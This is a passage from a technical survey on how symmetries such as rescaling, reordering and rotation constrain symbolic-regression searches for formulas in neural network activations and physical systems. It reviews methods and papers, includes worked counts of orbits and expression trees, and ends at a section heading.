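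But periodicity alone does not justify this list; the task matters too. The inputs are only labels, so we could rename the seven residues in any of 5,040 ways and rearrange the input weights to match. All of these renamings are also passive, and most of them turn a cosine of the old label into an irregular function of the new one. The usual order is special because of the addition table, which we would have to rename too, just as we have to rotate gravity together with the pendulum.

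### What rescaling and reordering exclude

Suppose that three activations in a ReLU network satisfy

h₃ = h₁ + h₂².

If we rescale the neurons by positive factors c₁, c₂ and c₃, the new activations h₁′, h₂′ and h₃′ satisfy

h₃′ = (c₃/c₁)·h₁′ + (c₃/c₂²)·h₂′².

In physics, adding a quantity to the square of another with the same units would be an error. Here, rescaling the variables keeps the form of such a formula and only introduces new constants. The same is true of any formula if each variable and the result can be multiplied by a free constant, so rescaling can't rule out any formula. Free constants create the same loophole in dimensional analysis.

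Keeping the constants fixed does not help either, because the formula would then have to hold for all choices of c₁, c₂ and c₃. Rescaling the third neuron alone changes only the left side, so every formula fails except h₃ = 0.

The Buckingham Pi theorem reduces n quantities with k independent units to n − k dimensionless quantities, so it leaves something to relate only when several quantities share a unit. In a ReLU network every neuron has, in effect, its own unit, so k equals n and no dimensionless quantities remain. Adding two activations in a formula can't be an error like adding metres to seconds, because no other neuron could be used to detect it.

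Some quantities don't change when a neuron is rescaled. One neuron's activations on two different inputs have the same unit, so their ratio is dimensionless. The product of an activation and its outgoing weight doesn't change either, because the scale factors cancel. These products are better search targets than raw activations, since their values don't depend on an arbitrary scale. But any formula may describe them, so choosing them as targets makes results comparable without making wrong formulas rarer.

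Reordering excludes a little more, namely formulas that use a neuron's position as a number. If neuron j computes cos(jx), shuffling the layer destroys that pattern, although it remains true that the layer contains cosines of certain frequencies. Reordering still allows relations between particular neurons, because it turns a relation between neurons 1, 2 and 3 into the same relation between, for example, neurons 8, 5 and 17.

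### What rotation excludes

Rotation mixes activations, so it can exclude formulas that rescaling leaves alone. Suppose two activations h₁ and h₂ belong to a layer whose basis is free, and we replace them with u₁ and u₂, where

h₁ = u₁·cos θ − u₂·sin θ and h₂ = u₁·sin θ + u₂·cos θ.

A formula containing only h₁² now becomes

h₁² = u₁²·cos² θ − 2u₁u₂·sin θ·cos θ + u₂²·sin² θ.

The u₁u₂ term is new, and no constant multiplying u₁² could replace it. By contrast, h₁² + h₂² equals u₁² + u₂² for every angle. More generally, a function of several vectors that stays the same under all rotations and reflections can depend only on their lengths and inner products. A search that imposes this symmetry allows h₁² + h₂² but excludes h₁² and h₁ + h₂².

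Here too, free constants can admit formulas that the symmetry constraint would otherwise exclude. The family αh₁² + βh₁h₂ + γh₂² keeps its form under rotation if α, β and γ may change, and it includes h₁². But such a formula needs three constants where one would do, so a search that penalises length discourages it.

It is harder to find a layer where rotation is exactly the right group. A ReLU layer is not symmetric under rotation, and imposing that symmetry would reject the correct formula for a single neuron. A layer without an activation function usually has too large a symmetry group, which also contains matrices that stretch one direction and not another. These matrices change lengths and inner products between activations, but they preserve the inner product of the activations with the next layer's weights, because those weights change in the opposite way. Rotation becomes the relevant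 group if something also fixes the lengths. A penalty on squared weights does this to some extent, since its value stays the same after a rotation but generally changes after a stretch.

### Force laws in a mixed basis

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) shows how a free basis affects a formula search. The paper trained graph networks to predict the accelerations of particles that attract or repel one another. One part of the network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages that each particle receives, and a second part computes the particle's acceleration from the total. The messages are analogous to forces, which physicists also add up to find a particle's acceleration.

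The messages need not equal the forces, however. If M is an invertible matrix, the network can use M times the force as its message. Adding these messages gives M times the total force, and the second part of the network can undo M. If the messages were a nonlinear function of the forces, the second part generally could not recover the total force from their sum. Cranmer and colleagues therefore expected messages with as many components as the force to be linear mixtures of the force's components.

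They tested this by fitting the strongest message components with weighted sums of the true force components, for four force laws in two and three dimensions. When they limited the messages to two or three components, matching the dimension of the space, the fits explained between 94.7% and 100% of the variance. With 100 components and nothing encouraging the network to use only a few, the fits explained at most 3.6%. Penalizing the size of the messages raised this to at least 97.7% in six of the eight cases but failed for both simulations of charged particles.

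The researchers then ran symbolic regression on the strongest message component. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, it found

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the differences in position and r is the distance. Apart from rounding and the small constant, this equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)·(1 − 1/r). The true force has the components −Δx·(1 − 1/r) and −Δy·(1 − 1/r). The search had found the right law, but along a tilted axis.

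The numbers 0.60 and 1.36 describe the direction that this component happened to represent, not the springs, and would be different in another basis. The factor 1 − 1/r is common to every direction, so it would stay the same. A symmetry constraint could direct a search towards this factor, but a program that examines one component at a time cannot impose one, because the constraint must apply to the whole message vector.

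The freedom can extend beyond a fixed matrix. For gravity-like forces in three dimensions, the formula was (0.021Δx·m₂ − 0.077Δy·m₂)/r³. The force is proportional to the masses of both particles, but the formula contains only m₂, the mass of the particle that sends the message. The second part of the network receives m₁, the mass of the other particle, separately, and m₁ cancels when the force is converted into an acceleration. How much of a law appears in an activation therefore depends on what information the rest of the network receives.

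### Formulas up to an invertible function

One response to such freedom is to look for only part of the formula. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, assume that a neuron computes f(x) = φ(g(x)), where g is a readable concept and φ is an unknown invertible function of one variable. They look for g without trying to find φ.

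The method uses gradients. The gradient of a function lists how fast it changes with each input, and by the chain rule

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x))·∇g(x).

The factor φ′(g(x)) is a single number, so it affects the gradient's length and possibly its sign, but not the line it points along. The program divides each gradient by its length and searches for a formula whose normalised gradients match the neuron's. Suppose the neuron computes exp(v² + x²), where v is a velocity and x a position. Its gradient is parallel to (v, x), as is that of v² + x², so the program accepts the simpler formula. It rejects v² + 2x², whose gradient is parallel to (v, 2x).

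When φ is unknown, only the contours can be determined, meaning which inputs give the neuron the same value. These are circles for v² + x² and ellipses for v² + 2x². The transformation group is much larger than the group of positive rescalings, but a formula is still rejected if its contours do not match the data. The group itself only lets one short formula stand for every function with the same contours. It is also looser than an intertwiner group, since the next layer's weights can cancel a change of scale but usually not an arbitrary φ.

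Patel and Wetzel tried the method on twelve problems with known answers. They trained networks to predict whether two data points belonged together, for example because they came from the same particle's trajectory, and interpreted a single neuron in each network. For a particle on a spring, whose energy is ½v² + ½x², the search returned v² + x². For 2 × 2 matrices, it returned the determinant with its sign reversed. All twelve results matched the known concept, sometimes after simplification or with slightly inaccurate constants. But they picked the expression closest to the correct one from each list of candidates. They report that this expression often lay where the error fell most steeply. A user who didn't know the answer could apply that rule too, but in some cases it would have chosen a different formula.

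The amount of evidence also depends on the number of inputs. With d inputs, a normalised gradient provides d − 1 independent numbers at each data point. With one input, it provides only a sign, so x, x³ and eˣ all match equally well. The method also needs inputs that can vary continuously. When the residues a and b in modular addition enter the network as bare labels, they have no neighbouring values, so an activation has no gradient with respect to them.

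## How a formula search is made to respect a symmetry

A program can enforce a symmetry after it writes a formula, while it writes or fits one, or before it starts, through the choice of variables. Enforcing the symmetry earlier saves more work but takes more mathematics for each new group. The tests described below used data from physical and biological systems or from known formulas. They show what the methods can do when somebody knows the right symmetry, but not how well they work on neural network activations.

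### Testing finished formulas

The simplest method is to let the program write any formula f and then check it numerically. The program picks random inputs x and transformations g, computes f(g·x) − f(x), and rejects the formula if the difference exceeds rounding error. For example, a² + 2b equals 7 at (1, 3) and 11 at (3, 1), so it fails the test for symmetry under swapping a and b. The inputs don't have to come from the data, because a formula can be evaluated anywhere.

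The program also doesn't need to try every transformation, because if two transformations each leave a formula unchanged, applying one after the other does too. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 possible orderings, but repeated swaps of neighbouring inputs can produce all of them, so the program only needs to test the nine possible neighbour swaps.

This method works with any group and any search program. For formulas built from smooth operations, a few random inputs will almost certainly reveal a violation. However, the program has already generated the formula and fitted its constants before the test, so the test saves little work. Also, the formula αx + βy is symmetric only if α = β, but a fit to imperfect data might return 1.02 and 0.99. A strict test would then reject the right formula, and loosening the test would admit formulas that are only nearly symmetric. Setting the constants equal and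 refitting before the test works better, but the program has to determine which constants to equate.

### Why unfinished formulas are harder to check

With units, a program can avoid this wasted effort by rejecting formulas before they are complete, as PhySO does at every symbol. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks an entire unfinished formula at once, by treating the units of the missing parts as unknowns and solving the resulting linear equations. Suppose the output is an area, x₁ and x₃ are the only lengths among the inputs, and the program considers using them only through their ratio x₁/x₃. The ratio is a valid quantity, but it has no units and nothing else could give the output units of area, so the program rejects this option without fitting anything.

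Swap symmetry doesn't allow the same shortcut, because a symmetric formula can have asymmetric parts. Swapping x and y changes x² but not x² + y², so a program that discarded every asymmetric part would never reach x² + y². Adding f(y, x) to any expression f(x, y) makes the total symmetric, so only a limit on length can rule out an unfinished sum. For example, if the program has written x² + and has room for only one more symbol, it can't complete a symmetric formula.

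A change of units multiplies each variable by a factor. The swap instead exchanges x and y, but it multiplies their sum, u = x + y, by 1 and their difference, v = x − y, by −1. In terms of u and v, x² + y² is (u² + v²)/2, and the swap multiplies both u² and v² by 1. A program that works with u and v can therefore check every part of a formula the way it would check units.

The same trick works for shifts in modular arithmetic, since increasing a by 1 multiplies the complex number e^(2πika/p) by a fixed factor. It fails for the full set of reorderings of three or more inputs, and for rotations in three dimensions, because the order of these transformations affects the result, while the order of multiplying by factors does not.

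Even where the trick works, it can reject formulas that respect the symmetry. The expression eᵛ + e⁻ᵛ stays the same when v changes sign, but the sign change doesn't multiply either term by a constant. A program that checks each term will therefore reject the sum. It can express this function only if its library includes the hyperbolic cosine, since eᵛ + e⁻ᵛ = 2 cosh v.

### Penalising violations

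Instead of rejecting asymmetric formulas, a program can give them a worse score. It minimises

error + λ · violation,

where the violation might be the average of (f(g·x) − f(x))² and λ sets how much symmetry counts. An evolutionary search can then keep x² for a while and later extend it to x² + y².

*Symmetry-Informed Governing Equation Discovery* (Yang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) uses such a penalty to find laws of motion from recorded trajectories. The laws have the form dx/dt = h(x), where x is the state of the system. If rotation is a symmetry, rotating the starting state and then letting the system run gives the same result as letting it run and then rotating the final state. The penalty is the difference between these two results for a very small rotation, divided by the size of the change the rotation causes so that it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the function.

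A penalty works with any search program. It can even use a transformation known only as a trained neural network, which can't be handled algebraically. But it doesn't guarantee that the resulting formula is exactly symmetric. For example, 1.01x + 0.99y violates swap symmetry only slightly, so its penalty is tiny. Someone also has to choose λ, and computing the penalty can take a lot of computation because this version has to simulate every candidate law. Some of the alternatives avoid the simulation but need higher derivatives, which amplify numerical errors.

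### Averaging over the group

For a finite group G, the program can write any formula f and replace it with its average over all |G| transformations:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(g·x).

Averaging x² + 3y over the swap of x and y gives ½(x² + 3y + y² + 3x). The average is always invariant, because transforming the input only rearranges the terms of the sum. The search doesn't lose any invariant functions, since each one is its own average.

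Averaging evaluates the formula once for each element of the group. That takes two evaluations per input for the swap, seven for the shifts that add k to a and subtract it from b modulo 7, and 3,628,800 for all reorderings of ten variables. For rotations, the sum becomes an integral, which the program usually has to approximate.

Many formulas also have the same average. For example, x, y and 2x − y all become (x + y)/2, while x − y becomes zero. Testing the same function repeatedly wastes time, although it doesn't produce more accidental matches. The program must also be set to count the length of either f or its average. If it counts the length of f, x² is scored as just as simple as before, even though it now stands for (x² + y²)/2.

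### Replacing the variables with invariants

A program can also compute invariants of the inputs first and search for a formula in those. Any formula it writes is then invariant, and it can check units, fit constants and count nodes as usual. The set of invariants has to be complete, meaning that every invariant function can be written in terms of its members. If a program's only input is x + y, all its formulas are symmetric in x and y, but it can't express xy, which is also symmetric.

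The following sets are complete:

| Transformation | Variables for the search |
|---|---|
| Adding p to a whole number a, with p odd | cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for k = 1, …, (p − 1)/2 |
| Reordering the numbers x₁, …, xₙ | The power sums sⱼ = x₁ʲ + … + xₙʲ for j = 1, …, n |
| Rotating and reflecting several vectors together | Their squared lengths and the inner products of all pairs |

With p = 7, every function of one residue is a weighted sum of seven functions, namely the three cosines, the three sines and a constant. The search needs the sines as well as the cosines because residues 2 and 5 have the same cosines. The pair with k = 1 would be enough, since it has different values for every residue and the others can be built from it with identities such as cos 2θ = 2cos² θ − 1, but supplying them all keeps the formulas short.

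Power sums show that invariants can make a simple formula longer. For two numbers, the product xy equals (s₁² − s₂)/2. For three, xyz equals

(s₁³ − 3s₁s₂ + 2s₃)/6,

which has fifteen nodes instead of five. A search that favours short formulas will therefore have more trouble finding a product of three inputs than it would with the raw variables. Adding the product to the list of variables solves this problem, but it makes the search larger and requires someone to suspect that the product matters.

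For rotations, whether using invariants reduces the number of variables depends on the number of vectors. Two vectors in three dimensions have six coordinates but only three invariants, namely two squared lengths and one inner product. Ten vectors have 30 coordinates and 55 such invariants, of which only 27 are independent, so the search has more variables than it would with coordinates. If reflections are not symmetries, the list of invariants also needs quantities that change sign under reflection, such as v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ for two vectors in the plane.

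Invariants alone can't describe an output that transforms with the input, such as a force, which has to turn when the positions of the particles turn. If the force depends only on the vector Δ from one particle to another, and rotations and reflections are symmetries, it must have the form φ(r)·Δ, where r is the length of Δ. Δ turns with the positions and φ(r) is invariant, so the program only has to search for φ, a function of one variable. For the springs that Cranmer and colleagues simulated, φ(r) is −(1 − 1/r). With several vectors, the output is a sum of such terms, one for each vector, and each coefficient can depend on all the invariants.

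### What invariants achieved in equation discovery

In *Discovering Symbolic Differential Equations with Symmetry Invariants*, Yang, Bhat and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on equations that relate a quantity to its rates of change in space and time. They rely on a theorem that such an equation has a given symmetry exactly when it can be written in terms of a complete set of invariants, which can contain derivatives as well as the variables themselves.

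The theorem doesn't determine which invariant should stand alone on the left side, so the program runs a separate search for each one and keeps the equation with the smallest relative error. A general procedure can compute the invariants, but its results can be complicated and poorly scaled, so the researchers rewrote them as simpler quantities. They also removed data points where computing an invariant would require dividing by zero.

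One test concerned Darcy flow, the steady flow of a fluid through a porous material. Writing u_x for the rate at which u changes in the x direction and u_xx for the rate at which u_x changes, the equation is

u_xx + u_yy = 8(x·u_x + y·u_y) − e^(4(x² + y²)).

It keeps its form under rotation about the origin. Three of the invariants are L = u_xx + u_yy, R = x·u_x + y·u_y and q = (x² + y²)/2. In terms of these, the equation becomes

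L = 8R − e^(8q).

Using invariants reduces the number of variables available to the program only from eight to seven. But with the raw variables, the program has to solve for something like u_xx, which takes 22 nodes on the right side, compared with eight nodes when it uses invariants. The improvement in this test probably comes mostly from the shorter formula.

The other two systems were the Boussinesq equation, which describes waves in shallow water, and a reaction–diffusion system with two interacting chemicals. The Boussinesq equation keeps its form when one shifts space or time or rescales all the quantities together. Its invariants are derivatives divided by suitable powers of u_x, much like dimensionless quantities in physics. In the reaction–diffusion system, the symmetry rotates the pair of concentrations (u, v), so one invariant is u² + v².

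Yang and colleagues ran each program 100 times per system on random samples of simulated data. They counted a run as successful if the equation contained exactly the right terms.

| Program and variables | Boussinesq | Darcy flow | Reaction–diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR, raw variables | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PySR, invariants | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Pretrained transformer, raw variables | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
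| Pretrained transformer, invariants | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sparse regression, raw variables | 0.00 | not applicable | 0.53 |
| Sparse regression, invariants | 1.00 | not applicable | 0.54 |

The pretrained transformer is a network trained on many generated examples to write a formula for a given dataset. The researchers suspect that it failed on two systems because the data from those systems looked too different from its training examples. Using invariants can't help a program that can't write the right formula in any variables.

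Sparse regression chooses a few terms from a fixed library and fits a coefficient to each. It failed on the Boussinesq equation with the raw variables because their library did not contain u_x². Symmetry therefore raised the success rate from 0 to 1 by supplying the missing term, not by shrinking the search. For the reaction–diffusion system, symmetry reduced the number of free coefficients from 38 to 28, but the success rate barely changed.

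Each version had to find the right terms in its own variables, so the programs with raw variables usually had to assemble a longer formula. The comparison is a reasonable measure of the practical benefit, but it doesn't separate the effect of excluding asymmetric formulas from the effect of shortening the right one, and only the exclusion would protect against spurious formulas.

### Restricting the grammar

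A grammar is a set of rules for building formulas, such as a rule that a sum consists of two expressions. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (Baig and Gillani, March 2026) describes SymLang, a program whose grammar gives every expression a type. The type records the expression's units, its behaviour under transformations such as rotation, and whether it is odd, even or neither. An odd function, such as x³, changes sign when its input does, while an even function, such as x², keeps the same value.

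For rotations, the grammar treats squared lengths and inner products as single symbols and forbids the separate coordinates. The program therefore never writes x² as a step towards x² + y², which avoids the problem with unfinished formulas. This builds the method of invariants into the grammar. If an outside force with a known frequency ω drives the system, the grammar also includes sin(ωt) and cos(ωt) as symbols. A search over activations in modular arithmetic could include sin(2πka/p) and cos(2πka/p) in the same way.

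Baig and Gillani report that these rules eliminate 71.3% of expression trees on average, before the program fits any constants. They say they measured this across their 133 test systems, for trees up to depth 12, but they give no counts of trees with and without the rules. Trees of that depth can have thousands of nodes, so nobody could list them all, and they don't explain how they estimated the share. They also attribute most of the reduction to units. The paper includes a caption for a figure that breaks down the reduction by type of constraint, but not the figure itself, so the contribution of symmetry is unknown. Even if the reported average is correct, removing 71.3% of trees shrinks the search by only a factor of 3.5, or 1.8 bits.

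The paper's other evidence has the same limitation. With 10% noise, SymLang found the right equation for 83.7% of the systems with the grammar and 66.2% without it. Removing the grammar also made the program take 4.2 times as long. But this removed the unit and symmetry constraints together. The paper claims that the advantage over PySR is largest in classical mechanics, where conservation of energy restricts the grammar most, and smallest for nonlinear oscillators. But its table shows a slightly larger advantage for oscillators (23.1 percentage points) than for mechanics (22.8).

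SymLang's rule for when to require an odd function shows how a constraint can exclude the right answer. As printed, the test requires an odd law if a trajectory y(t) has y(−t) close to −y(t). The trajectory y = tan t meets this condition exactly, but it satisfies dy/dt = 1 + y², whose right side is even, so the grammar would exclude the correct formula.

Restricting the parts of a formula can also be harmless, if every function that the restriction excludes in one form can still be written in another. *FS-KAN* (Elbaz, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. In these networks, each connection applies a learned curve to a single number, and each unit adds up the results. People can plot the curves and try to read a formula from them. *FS-KAN* builds in a permutation symmetry by using the same curve for connections that the permutation exchanges.

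They give the example of a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

(cos x₁ + 2) + (sin x₂ − 2) and (sin x₁ + 3) + (cos x₂ − 3).

The layer has the symmetry because swapping its inputs swaps its outputs, but its curves lack it because one cosine has 2 added and the other has 3 subtracted. The rule forbids this version but allows cos x₁ + sin x₂ and sin x₁ + cos x₂, which are the same functions. Elbaz and colleagues show that one can rewrite every symmetric layer this way.

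The proof covers single layers. For a network with several layers, they show that it can still approximate the same functions under the rule if it is allowed to be large enough, but this doesn't guarantee that short formulas stay short. For example, (x − y)² needs only one intermediate value, x − y. With shared curves, the layer has to compute both x − y and y − x, and the next layer adds half of each square.

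### Solving for the allowed coefficients

If the library of terms is fixed, one can work out in advance which coefficients give a symmetric formula. Take the library 1, x, y, x², xy and y², so that

f = w₀ + w₁x + w₂y + w₃x² + w₄xy + w₅y².

A small rotation moves the point (x, y) in the direction (−y, x). If f is invariant, its rate of change in that direction must be zero:

w₂x − w₁y + w₄(x² − y²) + 2(w₅ − w₃)xy = 0.

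This can hold at every point only if w₁, w₂ and w₄ are zero and w₃ equals w₅. The terms x² and y² both stay in the library but share a coefficient, which leaves two free coefficients, one for the constant and one for x² + y².

The 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues automates this calculation for laws of motion, where the output is a velocity that has to turn with the position. In the plane, the same six terms give twelve coefficients, six for each component of the velocity. Rotation symmetry leaves two free numbers, α and β, and the law becomes

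dx/dt = αx − βy and dy/dt = βx + αy.

In general, the symmetry gives a set of linear equations for the coefficients. The program finds all their solutions with a singular value decomposition, then fits only the remaining free parameters. Every law it can return satisfies the symmetry exactly, and it can still return any symmetric law that the library can express. It does not need to construct invariants first.

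This guarantee depends on the library. A rotation turns x² into a mixture of x², xy and y², so the library must contain all three. The researchers prove that all polynomials up to a given degree form a suitable library if the transformation acts on the variables by a matrix, as a rotation does. For other transformations, someone has to choose the terms carefully. The search cannot find formulas outside the library, even ones as simple as 1/(x + c) with an unknown constant c.

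Enforcing a symmetry this way also conflicts with the preference for short formulas. Sparse regression normally deletes terms whose coefficients are close to zero. Once the coefficients are written in terms of free numbers, one free number may control many terms, so setting most of the free numbers to zero can still leave a long formula. Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore look for a way to write the solutions so that each free number affects as few terms as possible.

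### Finding symmetries in the data

All six methods need someone to supply the symmetry group, but some other programs search the data for it. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) first trains a neural network to reproduce the data and then examines the network's gradients. The formula is meant to explain the data, and the network is only a tool for studying it.

The original AI Feynman could detect only a few relations, such as dependence on the difference or the product of two variables. The new version looks for any group of inputs that affect the output only through a single quantity h. Suppose f depends on x, y and z, but on x and y only through h = x² + y². The gradient with respect to x and y then points along (x, y), whatever the value of z. The program holds x and y fixed, varies z and checks whether this direction stays the same. It can therefore detect that some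 h exists before it searches for its formula. It tries groups of up to three inputs and chooses the one whose direction varies least.

Udrescu and colleagues chose twelve new test formulas with this general kind of structure before running either version. The new program solved all twelve and the original solved five. They also argue that if the network fits noise in the data, this will generally hide a symmetry rather than create one, which would make the program more likely to miss a formula than to return a spurious one.

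NestyNet III solves for the symmetry directly. It considers small movements of the input x in a direction Ax + b, where A is an unknown matrix and b an unknown vector. Such a movement is a symmetry if the output changes in a correspondingly simple way:

∇f(x)·(Ax + b) = α + β·f(x).

If α and β are both zero, f is invariant. Otherwise, f is equivariant, meaning that its value shifts or rescales in a prescribed way. For f = x² + y², the derivative along (−y, x) is zero, so rotating the input leaves f unchanged. The derivative along (x, y) is 2f, so enlarging the input rescales the output.

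The equation is linear in the unknowns A, b, α and β, and each data point supplies one equation, so a singular value decomposition finds all the solutions at once. The program then computes the corresponding invariants and adds them to its formula search as new variables. For sin(√2·x₀ − x₁), an earlier stage of the program, which tries only whole-number coefficients, returned x₀ − x₁. The new method found the correct combination to within 5 × 10⁻⁷. On a test function with no symmetry, it detected no symmetry at any noise level tested.

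Ibata and colleagues report that the program can certify a symmetry only if the gradients are accurate to about one part in a thousand. When they applied it to measurements of real galaxies, it did not certify any. In directions that the data barely covered, the gradients depended on the smoothness of the fitted network rather than on the galaxies. The same could happen in AI Feynman 2.0, and the argument about noise does not cover this problem.

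NestyNet also recovered all 120 formulas in a standard physics benchmark, using 2,000 training points for each. The program received the units of every variable, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of symmetry.

Methods of this kind look for transformations that one can apply in arbitrarily small steps, which excludes swapping two inputs or adding 1 to a residue. For modular addition with p = 7, however, gradients are unnecessary because one can compare a unit's activations directly on all 49 input pairs.

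## How much a symmetry shrinks the search

A symmetry can reduce both the number of distinct functions a search might return and the number of expressions the program has to generate, and the two reductions can differ greatly. The chance of an accidental match depends on the number of distinct functions, while the running time depends mostly on the number of expressions.

### Counting functions by their orbits

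A function on a finite set of inputs is a table with one entry per input. An invariant function is constant on each orbit, so the dimension of the space of invariant functions, which is the number of values one can choose freely, equals the number of orbits.

Burnside's formula gives this number without listing the orbits:

number of orbits = (1/|G|) · Σ fix(g).

Here |G| is the number of transformations in the group, fix(g) is the number of inputs that the transformation g leaves unchanged, and the sum runs over the whole group. Suppose two variables take ten values each, so the table has 100 entries. The identity, which does nothing, fixes all 100, and swapping the variables fixes the ten pairs with equal values, so there are (100 + 10)/2 = 55 orbits.

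With five such variables the table has 100,000 entries, and there are 120 ways to reorder the variables. A reordering fixes an entry if all the variables that trade places with one another have equal values:

| Reordering | How many | Entries fixed by each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 1 | 100,000 |
| Two variables swap | 10 | 10,000 |
| Two separate pairs swap | 15 | 1,000 |
| Three variables rotate | 20 | 1,000 |
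| Three rotate and the other two swap | 20 | 100 |
| Four variables rotate | 30 | 100 |
| All five rotate | 24 | 10 |

The total is 240,240, and dividing by 120 gives 2,002 orbits. The same count applies to polynomials. A polynomial in five variables with no exponent above nine has 100,000 coefficients, but if it is symmetric, only 2,002 of them can be chosen freely.

The table shrinks by a factor of 50, although the group has 120 members. Only the 30,240 entries with five different values have orbits of full size. The others contain repeated values, so some reorderings leave them unchanged. In general, the number of orbits lies between the number of entries divided by |G| and the number of entries. *On discrete symmetries of robotics systems* (2023) uses the same formula and limits to count the free weights in a network layer that respects a finite symmetry.

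Sometimes the reduction is far larger. *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks* (2018) counts the free weights in layers that respect any renumbering of a graph's nodes. With ten nodes, a layer that turns one number per pair of nodes into another number per pair has 10,000 weights, each labeled by four node numbers. Two weights must be equal if their labels have the same pattern of repeats. There are 15 such patterns, so the layer has 15 free weights (besides its biases), even with a hundred nodes.

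A search that imposes only some of a group's transformations may keep extra functions, but it also keeps every function that the whole group leaves unchanged. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) relies on this fact. In the five-variable table, invariance under swapping the first two variables leaves 55,000 free entries, and invariance under rotating all five leaves 20,008. Imposing both leaves 2,002, because combining that swap with rotations produces every reordering of the variables.

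### Removing variables and merging entries

Units shrink the search much more in the same example. If five quantities have three independent units, the Buckingham Pi theorem reduces them to two dimensionless variables. With ten values for each variable, the table has about 100 entries.

| Symmetry | Free entries, ten values per variable | Free entries, 100 values per variable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 10 billion |
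| All reorderings | 2,002 | about 92 million |
| Three independent rescalings | about 100 | about 10,000 |

Reorderings shrink a finer table by a factor of 109 instead of 50, and the factor can never exceed 120. Rescalings shrink it by a factor of a million instead of a thousand, because they remove three variables. Reordering merges entries but still leaves five variables, such as the five power sums.

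Continuous inputs can be counted only at a chosen resolution. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) uses the covering number, the smallest number of points such that every input lies within distance ε of one of them. For d variables, it grows roughly as (1/ε)ᵈ. A finite group G divides this number by at most about |G|, while a continuous group can reduce the exponent d by up to the number of independent directions in which it moves points.

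A finite group can shrink the search as much as a continuous one if its size grows with the table. Adding k to one residue and subtracting it from the other gives p different transformations, which reduce the p² input pairs to p groups, the same effect as removing a variable. In this respect, shifts in modular arithmetic are more like units than reorderings are.

A symmetry that modestly reduces the number of free rows in a function's table can greatly reduce the number of possible functions. A Boolean function of five inputs takes five values of 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. Its table has 32 rows, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such functions. If the order of the inputs does not matter, the output depends only on how many of them are 1, from zero to five. That leaves six free rows and 2⁶ = 64 functions, including majority (at least three ones) and parity (an odd number of ones). The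 number of free rows falls by a factor of about 5.3, while the number of functions falls by a factor of about 67 million, or 26 bits.

A symmetry may not shrink a formula search by this much. That reduction assumes every possible table is proposed equally often, but a search tries only tables that have a short formula, and most tables have none. The actual reduction depends on how many of the short formulas have the symmetry.

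### Counting expressions

The variables x and y and the operators + and × form eight expression trees with three nodes, since there are two choices for the operator and two for each of its arguments. Because x + y equals y + x and xy equals yx, these trees express six functions: 2x, x + y, 2y, x², xy and y². Only x + y and xy are unchanged when x and y are swapped.

The reduction from eight to six comes from the rules of arithmetic and would occur whatever the network computes. The reduction from six to two is the effect of the symmetry. Longer trees give the following counts:

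| Nodes | Expression trees | Distinct functions | Functions unchanged by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 64 | 19 | 1 |
| 7 | 640 | 73 | 9 |

The only symmetric function with five nodes is 2xy, written for example as x(y + y). Nine of the seven-node functions, about one in eight, are symmetric, including x² + y², (x + y)² and x + y + xy. A table of random zeros and ones for two ten-valued variables has a one in 2⁴⁵ chance of being symmetric. Short formulas are symmetric much more often than random tables because they have few parts, and addition and multiplication are symmetric.

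The saving should grow with formula length. The second half of a formula like f(x, y) + f(y, x) repeats the first with x and y swapped, so a symmetric formula has fewer free choices than an ordinary one of the same length. But seven nodes are too few to show how fast the saving grows.

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, provide counts at a more realistic size. They generated every formula with up to ten nodes from one variable, fitted constants and six operators. There were 5.2 million valid trees but only 134,234 different functions, so removing duplicates shrank the list by a factor of 39. The paper gives a larger factor of 1,250, but that starts from an estimated 168 million strings of symbols, most of which are not formulas at all. (Eight symbols in ten positions would in fact give over a billion strings.)

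Many of the duplicates involve constants. For example, θ₀ + θ₁x and θ₁ + θ₀x become the same formula after fitting, and θ₀ + θ₁ + x expresses the same functions as θ₀ + x. Using nearly the same operators and a more thorough method for detecting duplicates, Kronberger and colleagues found only 80,407 different functions with up to ten nodes. There were about 50 times as many trees, and that ratio grows exponentially with length.

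Removing duplicates saves time but does not reduce accidental matches, and removing only duplicates takes care. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (Kammerer, Kronberger and colleagues, 2021) uses a grammar that allows xy + xz but not x(y + z), which loses nothing because the two are equal. This kind of grammar can't prevent the program from writing both xy and yx, so the program also sorts the arguments of each sum and product and skips any formula it has already seen. The grammar also forbids nested functions such as sin(exp(x)), which the researchers consider too complex to be useful. That rule excludes more than duplicates, possibly including the right function.

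In the counts by Kronberger and colleagues, raising the limit from ten nodes to twelve multiplies the number of functions by 13.5, so each extra node adds nearly two bits to the search. A symmetry that removes three bits therefore offsets one or two extra nodes.

Baig and Gillani give a far more optimistic formula, in which reducing the number of operators from n to m shrinks the search at depth ℓ from the order of e^(n^ℓ) to e^(m^ℓ). At depth three, going from eight operators to four would shrink it from e⁵¹² to e⁶⁴. But if each operator takes two arguments, a tree of that depth contains at most seven operators, so halving the choices for each one reduces the number of trees of any given shape by a factor of at most 2⁷ = 128.

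### The effect of fewer variables on expressions

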